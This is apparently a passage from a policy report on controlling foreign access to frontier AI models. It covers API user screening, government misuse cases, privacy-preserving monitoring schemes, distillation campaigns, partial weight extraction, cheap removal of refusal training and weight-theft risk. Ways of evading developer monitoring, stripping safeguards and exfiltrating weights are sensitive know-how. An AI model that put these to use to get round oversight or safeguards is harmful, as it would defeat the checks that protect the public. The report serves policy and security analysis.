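A provider state may want to admit users from some countries and exclude others, or allow civilian uses and forbid military ones. Account records are a poor basis for either distinction. An internet address shows only where a connection appears to come from, and a user abroad can rent a server in the United States. A company registered in one country may employ citizens of many countries. Anthropic ran into this problem with the US directive of June 2026.

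Cloud resellers make oversight harder. Many organisations use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and Anthropic says the cloud company holds the retained logs in those cases. The developer has to rely partly on the cloud company to know who the customer is and investigate problems.

Unauthorised resellers deliberately hide their customers. The platform behind the chikungunya request served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutes in countries where Anthropic offers no service. It routed their traffic through American machines and concealed the content by using a service with a no-retention contract. Another reseller passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One of these customers drafted a complete grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour. In both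 cases, the developer saw what looked like a single busy account.

Some users do not know whose model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI had sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers over ten days, partly to collect the answers as training data. Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers thought they were talking to Moonshot's model, Kimi. One of them, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu. Anthropic could not have screened this user by nationality, because the user had never tried to get access to Claude.

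Access between governments is easier to screen because the developer can sign a contract with a named ministry, forbid onward transfer and accept requests only from the ministry's network. The developer then has to trust the ministry to supervise its staff and contractors. This supervision can stop a contractor who breaks the ministry's rules, but not one who misuses the model on the ministry's orders.

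### When the government is the misuser

A government that has signed an agreement easily passes the identity check, and much of the misuse it might attempt looks like routine government work. Surveillance requires databases, translation and document summaries, which a foreign ministry also needs to handle its cables. Officials can say that the people on a list are terrorists, and a developer abroad has little means of checking. Similarly, if a cyber agency uses a model to find a flaw in widely used software, the developer may see the discovery but not whether the agency reports the flaw or keeps it for an attack.

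China and Iran account for most of the surveillance cases that Anthropic described in September 2026. In one case, a municipal cyber police unit in China used Claude to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Deciding to ban such users is easy because Anthropic does not offer its service in either country.

In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system can compile a dossier on any phone number. At the operator's request, the consultant removed the step that required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account but could not stop the finished system, which runs inside Mali on locally hosted models.

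A developer may find it harder to cut off a government that is a partner of the provider state. A user working for the United Arab Emirates managed around 300 fake social media accounts, compiled files on members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic linked the operation to Emirati government officials with high confidence. The Emirates are also an American partner in the Abu Dhabi campus. A developer can easily ban one account, but cutting off a whole Emirati ministry would create a diplomatic problem for the provider state, which might press the developer to reconsider.

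The developer also has fewer places to report misuse by a state than misuse by a criminal gang. It can report a gang to the police in the country concerned, but when a state misuses the model, those police may be the ones doing it. The developer can still tell its own government, other companies and, in some cases, the victims.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft faced such a decision about an American ally in 2025. On 6 August The Guardian, working with two other outlets, reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry into Israel's use* identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence. The arrangement had been secret for years, according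 to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

Microsoft opened a review on 15 August. About six weeks later its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Because they also protect the privacy of customers' data, the company examined its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages without opening any of the Israeli defence ministry's files. Those records supported parts of The Guardian's report by showing that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services.

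The crucial information came from outside Microsoft. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources knew things Microsoft could not find out because of its privacy commitments. A provider that promises not to look at its customers' data may have to depend on journalists and whistleblowers, who are more likely to come forward in a country with an active press than in a closed one.

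Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that an outside law firm, Covington & Burling, also worked without seeing the customer's content, and that its final findings matched the earlier ones. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate, and continued to supply other services, including translation and help with cybersecurity. The summary also mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a rival cloud. If it did, Microsoft ended only its own involvement in the surveillance. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* criticised the inquiry for never examining the data.

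Microsoft has since promised to make closer checks before signing national security contracts and to review how it oversees employees' security clearances abroad. The review matters because an employee with clearance from a customer's government may know what a project is for but be legally barred from telling headquarters.

The case mostly concerned stored files, so it is only a partial guide to APIs, where the developer normally logs what users send. But a developer that agrees to keep no logs is in much the same position as Microsoft. It can see how much a ministry uses the service and when, but has to guess why.

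### The logs contain the secrets

The same logs are a danger to the foreign ministry because, under a 30-day rule, an American company would hold a copy of the ministry's plans for trade talks with the United States. Anthropic's staff cannot normally read retained conversations. If the automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each time they do is logged in a tamper-proof record. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless it is under investigation or the law requires it to be kept.

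The provider state may also be able to get the logs through legal orders. Anthropic, for example, handles government and law enforcement requests that can cover conversation content as well as account records. A ministry cannot tell from its contract whether a court in the provider state has ordered the company to hand over the ministry's cables.

Storing data in the user's own country offers only limited protection. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but runs models within the region in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Account details and usage statistics may still leave the region. An intelligence service could learn something from a surge in requests the night before a summit, even without seeing the text. OpenAI also remains subject to American courts wherever it stores the data.

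Anthropic's investigations show how much a developer can learn. It found that DeepSeek had passed its customers' requests to Claude, and that some contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic publicly described this and other findings, and shared the results of its chikungunya investigation with government authorities. These users were unauthorised, and a paying ministry would have better protection under its contract. But the provider would have the same technical ability to see the ministry's secrets, and the ministry has to consider what the provider state might do with that ability in a serious dispute.

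The simplest precaution is to send only unclassified material through the API, but the ministry would lose the model's help with its most sensitive work, where that help might matter most.

### Monitoring without reading everything

**No-retention contracts** give the recipient the most privacy. The developer still runs its automatic checks on each request, then discards the content, so it cannot compare requests over several days, which is how Anthropic caught GTG-1002. The chikungunya platform exploited this gap, and its users continued to reach Claude through partners with no-retention terms after Anthropic banned the operator's accounts.

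For this reason Anthropic ended no-retention terms for its strongest models in June 2026, though it later restored them for some customers while it developed an alternative. OpenAI still offers them but reserves the right to withdraw them for particular models and customers after written notice. A ministry that relies on a no-retention promise can therefore lose either the promise or access to the model.

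**Automated summaries of use** are a newer approach. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys only the customer has. Software examines related requests together and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any problem, but not the text of the requests. The customer sees the full alert and can show OpenAI the evidence in order to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

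Anthropic announced its own version a month later in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own keys, while Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse. Any warning goes directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at the data. Anthropic designed this with more than 100 customers, including large banks, many of which found it difficult to use models that required retention.

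Both systems could help a ministry catch a thief using its key or an employee breaking its rules. But if the ministry itself ordered the surveillance, a warning only tells it that its misuse has been detected. When Anthropic announced its system, it did not explain what would happen if a customer ignored a warning. OpenAI's system gives the company a signal it can act on, but the signal is weak grounds for cutting off a ministry. If it reads "surveillance, high severity" and the ministry replies that the matter is a state secret, OpenAI has to accept that answer or suspend a government without having seen the evidence.

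The ministry also takes on some risk. It must let foreign software read its cables and trust that the software reports no more than the developer promised, which is hard to check from outside. The software may also raise false alarms, which the ministry could clear up only by revealing the material it wanted to protect.

**A jointly chosen body** could review flagged records inside the recipient state and tell the developer only whether there had been a breach. Toh and Jain propose independent regulation of access, which the two states could extend to monitoring by appointing reviewers who hold security clearance from both.

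Such a review body could judge context that software misses, and a ministry could explain itself without giving the file to a foreign company. But the recipient would have to show secrets to people it does not fully control, and the provider would have to accept decisions it could not check. A government that was misusing the model might also appoint reviewers who would protect it. The body would be too slow to stop an attack that takes three hours, so the developer would still need the power to suspend access during a review. The recipient would want a strict time limit on that power, because a false accusation could otherwise become a pretext for cutting off its access.

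| Arrangement | What the provider loses | What the recipient state loses | If the government itself is the misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps full logs for 30 days | Customers who cannot accept the terms | Secrecy from the developer and possibly from the provider state | The developer can find patterns and read the evidence |
| No-retention contract | The ability to compare requests over time | Little secrecy, but the developer may withdraw the terms | The developer sees single requests and usage figures, and may depend on outside sources |
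| Automated signal to the developer | The evidence behind the signal | Some secrecy about its activities, and protection from false alarms | The developer can act, but on very little information |
| Automated warning to the customer | Direct knowledge of what the customer did | Little secrecy, if the software works as promised | The warning goes to the misuser |
| Joint review body | Speed and the final decision | Secrecy from the reviewers | The reviewers can find out, if they are independent |

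A provider could reasonably use different arrangements for different ministries. A health ministry that processes patient records is mainly at risk from stolen keys and careless staff, so warnings sent to the customer may be enough. An interior ministry or cyber agency could do far more harm deliberately, so the provider has good reason to insist on receiving alerts itself or on joint review. But these bodies also have the most to hide and are the most likely to choose an open-weight model that nobody else can monitor.

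## Can a model be copied through its API?

Someone with API access can copy some of a strong model's abilities without having its weights. In a process called distillation, they collect many outputs from the model (the teacher) and train a second model (the student) to produce similar ones. The teacher's developer can ban the account, but it cannot take back the outputs it has already sent, which can still be used for training.

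A company that wants its model to write better software can send thousands of programming problems to the teacher, run the code that comes back and discard whatever fails. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the remaining problems and solutions. It can also have the teacher mark the student's attempts, and train the student to earn better marks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude to mark answers in this way.

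Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They have better training data than an API user, who normally gets only the finished text, because they can also see the probability that the large model assigns to every possible next word. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is about permission. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic does not allow such use without permission.

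### Recovering the weights themselves

Distillation produces a different model that behaves somewhat like the teacher. Recovering the teacher's weights is much harder, and researchers have shown it only for a small part of a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack on the last layer, which turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every possible next word. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores follow a pattern that can be detected with linear algebra. The researchers used scores from OpenAI's API to work out the list's length and, apart from some mathematical ambiguity, the layer's weights. This cost less than $20 for each of two small models, and they estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

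The earlier layers, which perform most of the model's computation, stayed hidden. A provider state therefore has much more reason to worry about distillation than about a recipient reconstructing the weights.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. They mainly wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and tool use. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers and matched MiniMax's activity to the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

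Freifeld (2026) reported a later and larger case in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

OpenAI made its accusation in a February memo to a US House committee. The News quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and written code to collect outputs for distillation. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Lawfare notes that Google also reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

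DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, nor did Alibaba about Anthropic's letter. But China's Ministry of Commerce did respond after Americans accused Moonshot of distilling their models to build Kimi K3. It denied that Chinese companies had done this and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September the ministry called the American allegations groundless, complained of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

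The figures come from companies that compete with the accused and want government help against them. But Chinese researchers have also published evidence that distillation is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a separate review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found military researchers training systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. These documents show that distillation happens, but they cannot confirm the scale of the campaigns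 Anthropic describes.

The US government has gone further than the companies. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI added StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence for this.

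Some of the agencies' dates also cannot be right. They write that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two for later versions, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which American models DeepSeek used to train each of its own.

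So far the US government has mostly responded with warnings and advice. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation. Lawfare doubted the memo would deter them. In July American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators, who said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. The September advisory recommended that American companies improve detection, alter their responses to suspected distillers and share information with each other.

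Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation as of June, according to Osmonbekov (2026). By mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was still before Congress in November, when Hansen (2026) urged its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

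### What would the answers cost?

A rough calculation shows why distillation is attractive. Developers charge for output by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case produced 2,000 output tokens, and the price was $25 per million tokens, the total would be 57.6 billion tokens at a cost of $1.44 million. The table applies the same assumptions to Anthropic's other cases.

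| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Output at 2,000 tokens each | Bill at $25 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.3 billion tokens | $7,500 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 6.8 billion tokens | $170,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 26 billion tokens | $650,000 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 57.6 billion tokens | $1.44 million |

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $500 million on final training runs in 2024. The Alibaba bill is about 0.3% of that, and it would still be less than 3% at ten times the assumed price.

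However, the calculation counts only the answers and leaves out the fees for the requests, though resellers may have charged less than the official price. More importantly, $1.44 million of answers would be of little use to a country with no AI industry. The copier also needs a capable student model, chips to train it further and run it for customers, and engineers who can choose useful questions, discard bad answers and find out which mixture of data works. Alibaba had already spent heavily on training its own model, and Anthropic itself argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

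The three agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. If they mean the price of the answers, the omission looks small from the table, at least for the exchanges Anthropic found. The argument is stronger if they mean what American companies spent developing the abilities behind those answers, because DeepSeek may have saved a great deal on research by starting from the answers.

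### How much of the ability carries over?

DeepSeek's own research gives good evidence of how well a model can be copied from its outputs, because the company knew exactly what the original model had produced. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had generated. One of these, built on an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it scored only 47% on the mathematics competition.

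So a much smaller model can acquire most of a teacher's measured skill in a narrow field, but DeepSeek had favourable conditions. It had R1's full reasoning, while American developers now hide much of theirs, and a program can easily check answers to mathematics problems. A copier would find it harder to collect good examples of long projects or unusual judgement. Reuters concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, but can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to operate. ASIS International reports Kratsios's warning that copies may seem comparable on selected benchmarks, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that their abilities may not hold up over time.

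It is harder to say how much distillation has contributed to China's best models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. The timing of Kimi K3's release gives their view some support. The three agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Data from Fable 5 could have improved the last stages of training but can hardly account for the whole model.

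Recent events at Z.AI suggest that both explanations are partly right. The company missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said this was partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If the source is right, Z.AI had been relying on the outputs of American models. But the same month it released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times its size because of a new design.

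### Do the safeguards carry over?

Anthropic, an interested party, predicts that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and there are good reasons to believe this. The filters and account checks around the teacher stay with the developer. The teacher's trained refusals can carry over only if the copier includes them in the training data. Someone collecting solutions to programming problems will get few refusals and can discard them.

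A Chinese company's model trained on Claude's outputs is also unlikely to pick up Claude's safety habits without anyone noticing. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a student model could pick up a teacher's traits from apparently unrelated data. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a teacher that favoured owls began to favour owls too. But the effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, as Claude and the Chinese company's model do.

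The copier can add its own safeguards, which may be very different from the original model's. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to train its own models to steer users away from those subjects. If the copier then publishes the student's weights, anyone can remove these restrictions by fine-tuning.

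### Defences, and what they cost honest users

**Rate limits** cap how much an account can request, which slows down a large copying campaign but also a ministry that needs to translate a whole archive in a month. **Detection of unusual traffic** can also flag legitimate users. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive requests that focus on a few abilities valuable for training, and a health ministry that sends a million patient notes with the same instructions would match much of that description. The ministry can reduce the risk of a false alarm by telling the developer about the project in advance, but it then has to reveal more about its work.

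**Hiding the model's reasoning** denies copiers some of the most useful training material. Claude's API returns the reasoning encrypted, and Anthropic has recently limited how customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation that contains it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the limits apply to all API accounts using its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several older models they apply only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Honest developers may get error messages and have to rewrite their software, or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens. A foreign ministry that signs up now faces these problems on some older models where a customer with an older account does not. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for the ministry to check how the model reached a conclusion.

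The three agencies also recommend **altering the answers** that suspected distillers receive without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning. This may work well against a real distiller, who will not know which data to discard. But SecureWorld notes that distillers are hard to tell apart from large legitimate customers, and that heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. A hospital should not have to guess whether this is happening to it. The agencies say that companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, and a recipient state could ask for the same promise in its contract.

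**Contract terms** do little to stop a company that uses false names, but they do bind an honest recipient. Suppose the health ministry wants to train a small model on the API's answers so that rural clinics can use it offline. This is also distillation, and it might be allowed because the clinics' model would hardly compete with the developer's, but the ministry should get written permission first. Otherwise, it could lose its access for breach of contract by trying to become less dependent on the API.

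### How far does an API keep a model at home?

An API keeps the weights with the provider, but a user can still copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The provider can stop an account from collecting more answers, but it can't take back those already collected. How much this matters depends mainly on who is copying. China has strong models, skilled engineers and many chips, so it can use the outputs of American models to build competitive products. A recipient state without these could make useful small models for particular tasks, but it would not become a serious rival through distillation.

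Chinese developers did not need official access for the campaigns that Anthropic describes, so distillation is a weak reason to deny API access to most friendly states. The main risk from a friendly state is that someone there resells access, so the provider has good reason to insist on rules against onward transfer and to enforce them.

API access remains less risky than weight transfer, even though a model can be distilled through it. A recipient with the weights has the whole model at once and can distil it without rate limits or monitoring by the developer. An API user gets only part of the model's ability, has to do considerable work to use it, and must return to the API whenever the original model improves. The provider can further limit copying by vetting users or offering narrow finished applications, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but honest recipients then also get less from the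 model.

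## What control remains after the weights are handed over?

Once a recipient has a usable copy of the weights, the developer loses almost all technical control over it. Suppose a health ministry receives a foreign model to process patient records. The interior ministry then takes a copy and uses it to look for political opponents among the patients. The transfer agreement forbids this, but nothing in the weights prevents it, and the developer may never find out.

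### The levers that depend on hosting

A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access and retire the model. Toh and Jain point out that it loses all of these controls over a copy that someone else has downloaded.

The developer can no longer monitor how the interior ministry uses the model, because the ministry's requests travel only between its own computers. Nor can the developer limit the rate of those requests, so the ministry can search as many records as its chips allow. An investigation of a breach would need logs, which the ministry may choose not to keep, and the officials who broke the agreement would decide which ones to hand over. The developer can revoke the ministry's legal permission to use the model, but the ministry's copy will keep working. Hardware that keeps the weights locked could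 preserve some control, but only if the ministry never gets a usable copy.

The developer keeps only partial control over updates after a transfer. When it finds a weakness in a model it hosts, it can correct the model once for every user. After a transfer, it can only send a corrected version, which the recipient may not install. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that when many applications rest on a few open models, they share the same flaws, and nobody can make all of them adopt a repair. A recipient may also have good reasons to wait. For example, a hospital that has spent months testing one version will not want a new one that answers differently.

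The developer's safety tests also lose much of their value, because they cover only the version it tested. If the health ministry fine-tunes the model on its own records, and the interior ministry then combines the fine-tuned model with a search tool and a database of phone numbers, nobody has tested the resulting system.

### Can the safeguards inside the weights survive?

The model's trained refusals are transferred with the weights, but for years it has been cheap to remove them by further training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 model, for less than $200 of computing. This was still largely the position in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute judged in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

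A recipient can even weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models less safe. The health ministry might therefore make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests while teaching it medical vocabulary, and would need to test its refusals again afterwards.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because the model never learns it. Someone who removes the refusals still has to collect the missing material and teach it to the model. This approach makes most sense for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. It would do much less against cyberattacks, because a model that can find software flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker. It would not stop the interior ministry, which needs only a model that can read and sort records.

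AISI concluded that no current approach guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk meaningfully. Any such method is also less likely to work against a state than against most other recipients, since a state may employ the specialists and own the data needed to restore what the developer left out. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set more cautious limits on dangerous abilities for models they plan to release openly, because they can't rely on later controls to contain the risk. By the same reasoning, a state that plans to transfer a model should assess it as if it never refused a request, and then decide whether it would trust the recipient with it.

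### One recipient or everyone

Far fewer people can misuse a model transferred to one state than one released with open weights. A transfer gives that ability to the recipient's officials, staff and contractors, and to anyone who steals the file, while an open release extends it to anyone who has the necessary chips or can pay a hosting company. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026), for example, grants permission free of charge to anyone who obtains a copy.

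The provider also knows whom to hold responsible. The agreement can specify the buildings where the recipient may keep the weights, forbid it to pass them on, and require it to install updates, report break-ins and delete the weights when the agreement ends. If a newspaper exposes the interior ministry's search for opponents, the provider state can withdraw technical help, withhold the next model and demand that the search stop. These measures don't force the ministry to comply, and the provider can take them only after someone discovers the breach. But a developer can do much less about an anonymous person who downloaded an open model and ignored the licence.

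The difference lasts only as long as the copy stays with the recipient. If one of the recipient's employees publishes the file, the transfer becomes an open-weight release that nobody can reverse. Meta's LLaMA leaked this way in 2023. The American research institute RAND (2024) counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. LLaMA was one, and the second involved the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Tracing a leaked file to its source might help the provider punish the culprit, but it would not undo the leak.

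A government that steals a strong model would more likely run it in secret than publish it, since publishing would alert the owner and give rivals the same advantage. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So the absence of known thefts by states is only weak evidence that the models are safe.

### How long does copying take?

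Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, shows how quickly a very large model can leave a building. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes weights in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, for each:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes

A fast data-centre connection carries 10 gigabits, or 10 billion bits, per second. At full speed, copying the 11.2 trillion bits takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. The real file is somewhat larger, because some parts are stored more precisely, and connections rarely reach full speed, but a thief could still finish within an hour. At one gigabit per second, the same copy takes about three hours.

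These figures suggest limiting the speed of a site's outgoing connection as a defence. A model that answers in text sends out very little data, so a site could serve many users at one megabit per second. At that speed, the whole file would take about 130 days to get out, which gives guards a reasonable chance to notice. RAND recommends building such a limit into hardware, where an intruder cannot switch it off with software. Some of its experts thought output limits were extremely useful and barely inconvenienced honest users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

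*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, reports that Anthropic uses network controls to limit outgoing data but does not yet enforce the limit in hardware. After a weight transfer, the recipient decides whether to set such a limit at its own site. A limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the recipient also needs guards and searches.

### The weakest holder

Every holder has the same file, so a thief needs to steal only one copy. RAND makes this point about extra copies within a single company, where someone can steal the weights from a less secure copy however good the main defences are. Transfers to other states create more copies and put them in the hands of organisations that the developer does not control.

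An example with invented numbers shows how much the weakest site matters. Ten states each hold a copy of the weights. In nine of them, the copy has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, and in the tenth it has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks during the year is 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.80), or about 27%. Halving the risk in the nine careful states lowers the total only to about 24%, while cutting the tenth state's risk to 1% lowers it to below 10%. The real imbalance is probably greater, because a capable attacker looks for the weak site first.

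RAND's report defines five levels of site security according to the attackers each should stop. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. These include stolen passwords, bribery, tampering with equipment before delivery and armed break-ins.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures |
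|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Strong login procedures and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, with a log of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Access through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data and confidential computing |
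| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its assessments of the upper levels are also the least certain. Some of the experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

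Reports since then place the leading developers in the lower half of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3, which would not be enough against a determined state. Another commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, finds Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible and guesses that OpenAI is slightly above that. Both are outside judgements, and the companies publish too little to confirm or refute them. Recent lapses give some support to the doubts. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access the company had given to a contractor. The group was able to use the model, which is much less serious than taking the weights, but a third party's access was again the weak point.

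A recipient state might protect the weights better than the developer does. A developer has to keep its model connected to millions of customers, whereas a defence ministry could run its copy on an isolated network for a few hundred analysts, in a building it already guards for other secrets. The state loses this advantage if it uses the same copy to serve hospitals, schools and tax offices, since each connection gives an attacker another way in.

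RAND's levels are also little help against the recipient itself. They mostly cover foreign states that have to steal the weights in secret, and RAND warns that security is much harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. In a weight transfer, the recipient's government may own the building and employ the guards, and the security measures will not stop it from giving its intelligence service a second copy if it wants to.

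Access to the weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, according to RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A recipient with good engineers could use what it learns in its own models without copying the file to anyone.

### Chips, staff and age

The holder of a large model still needs chips to run it. For running Kimi K3 efficiently, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, connected by very fast data links. A much smaller installation will also work. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with a widely used open-source program, specifies at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines if the service has many users.

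Memory mostly determines the minimum hardware. The guide estimates that the model needs 1,680 gigabytes. Nvidia's older H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a standard machine with eight of them has 1,128, which is too little. The guide recommends two such machines, which together have 2,256. A health ministry or a well-funded criminal group could buy sixteen chips, so the hardware requirement limits the scale of use more than it limits who can use the model. Sixteen chips could support a small team of hackers but would be too few to process the messages of a whole population.

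Open-weight release weakens even this limit, because hosting companies will run a published model for anyone who pays. AISI used such companies in its tests and estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A host can still refuse a customer it suspects. A transfer agreement can forbid the receiving state from using outside hosts, in which case the state has to build its own data centre or leave the model idle.

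Skilled staff are the second constraint. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes expertise and a great deal of computing. This offers limited protection, because one capable group can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for people who could not have made it themselves.

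The third is age, because a fixed copy does not improve while newer models do. In a small example from *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3. The two models are the same size, and Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further.

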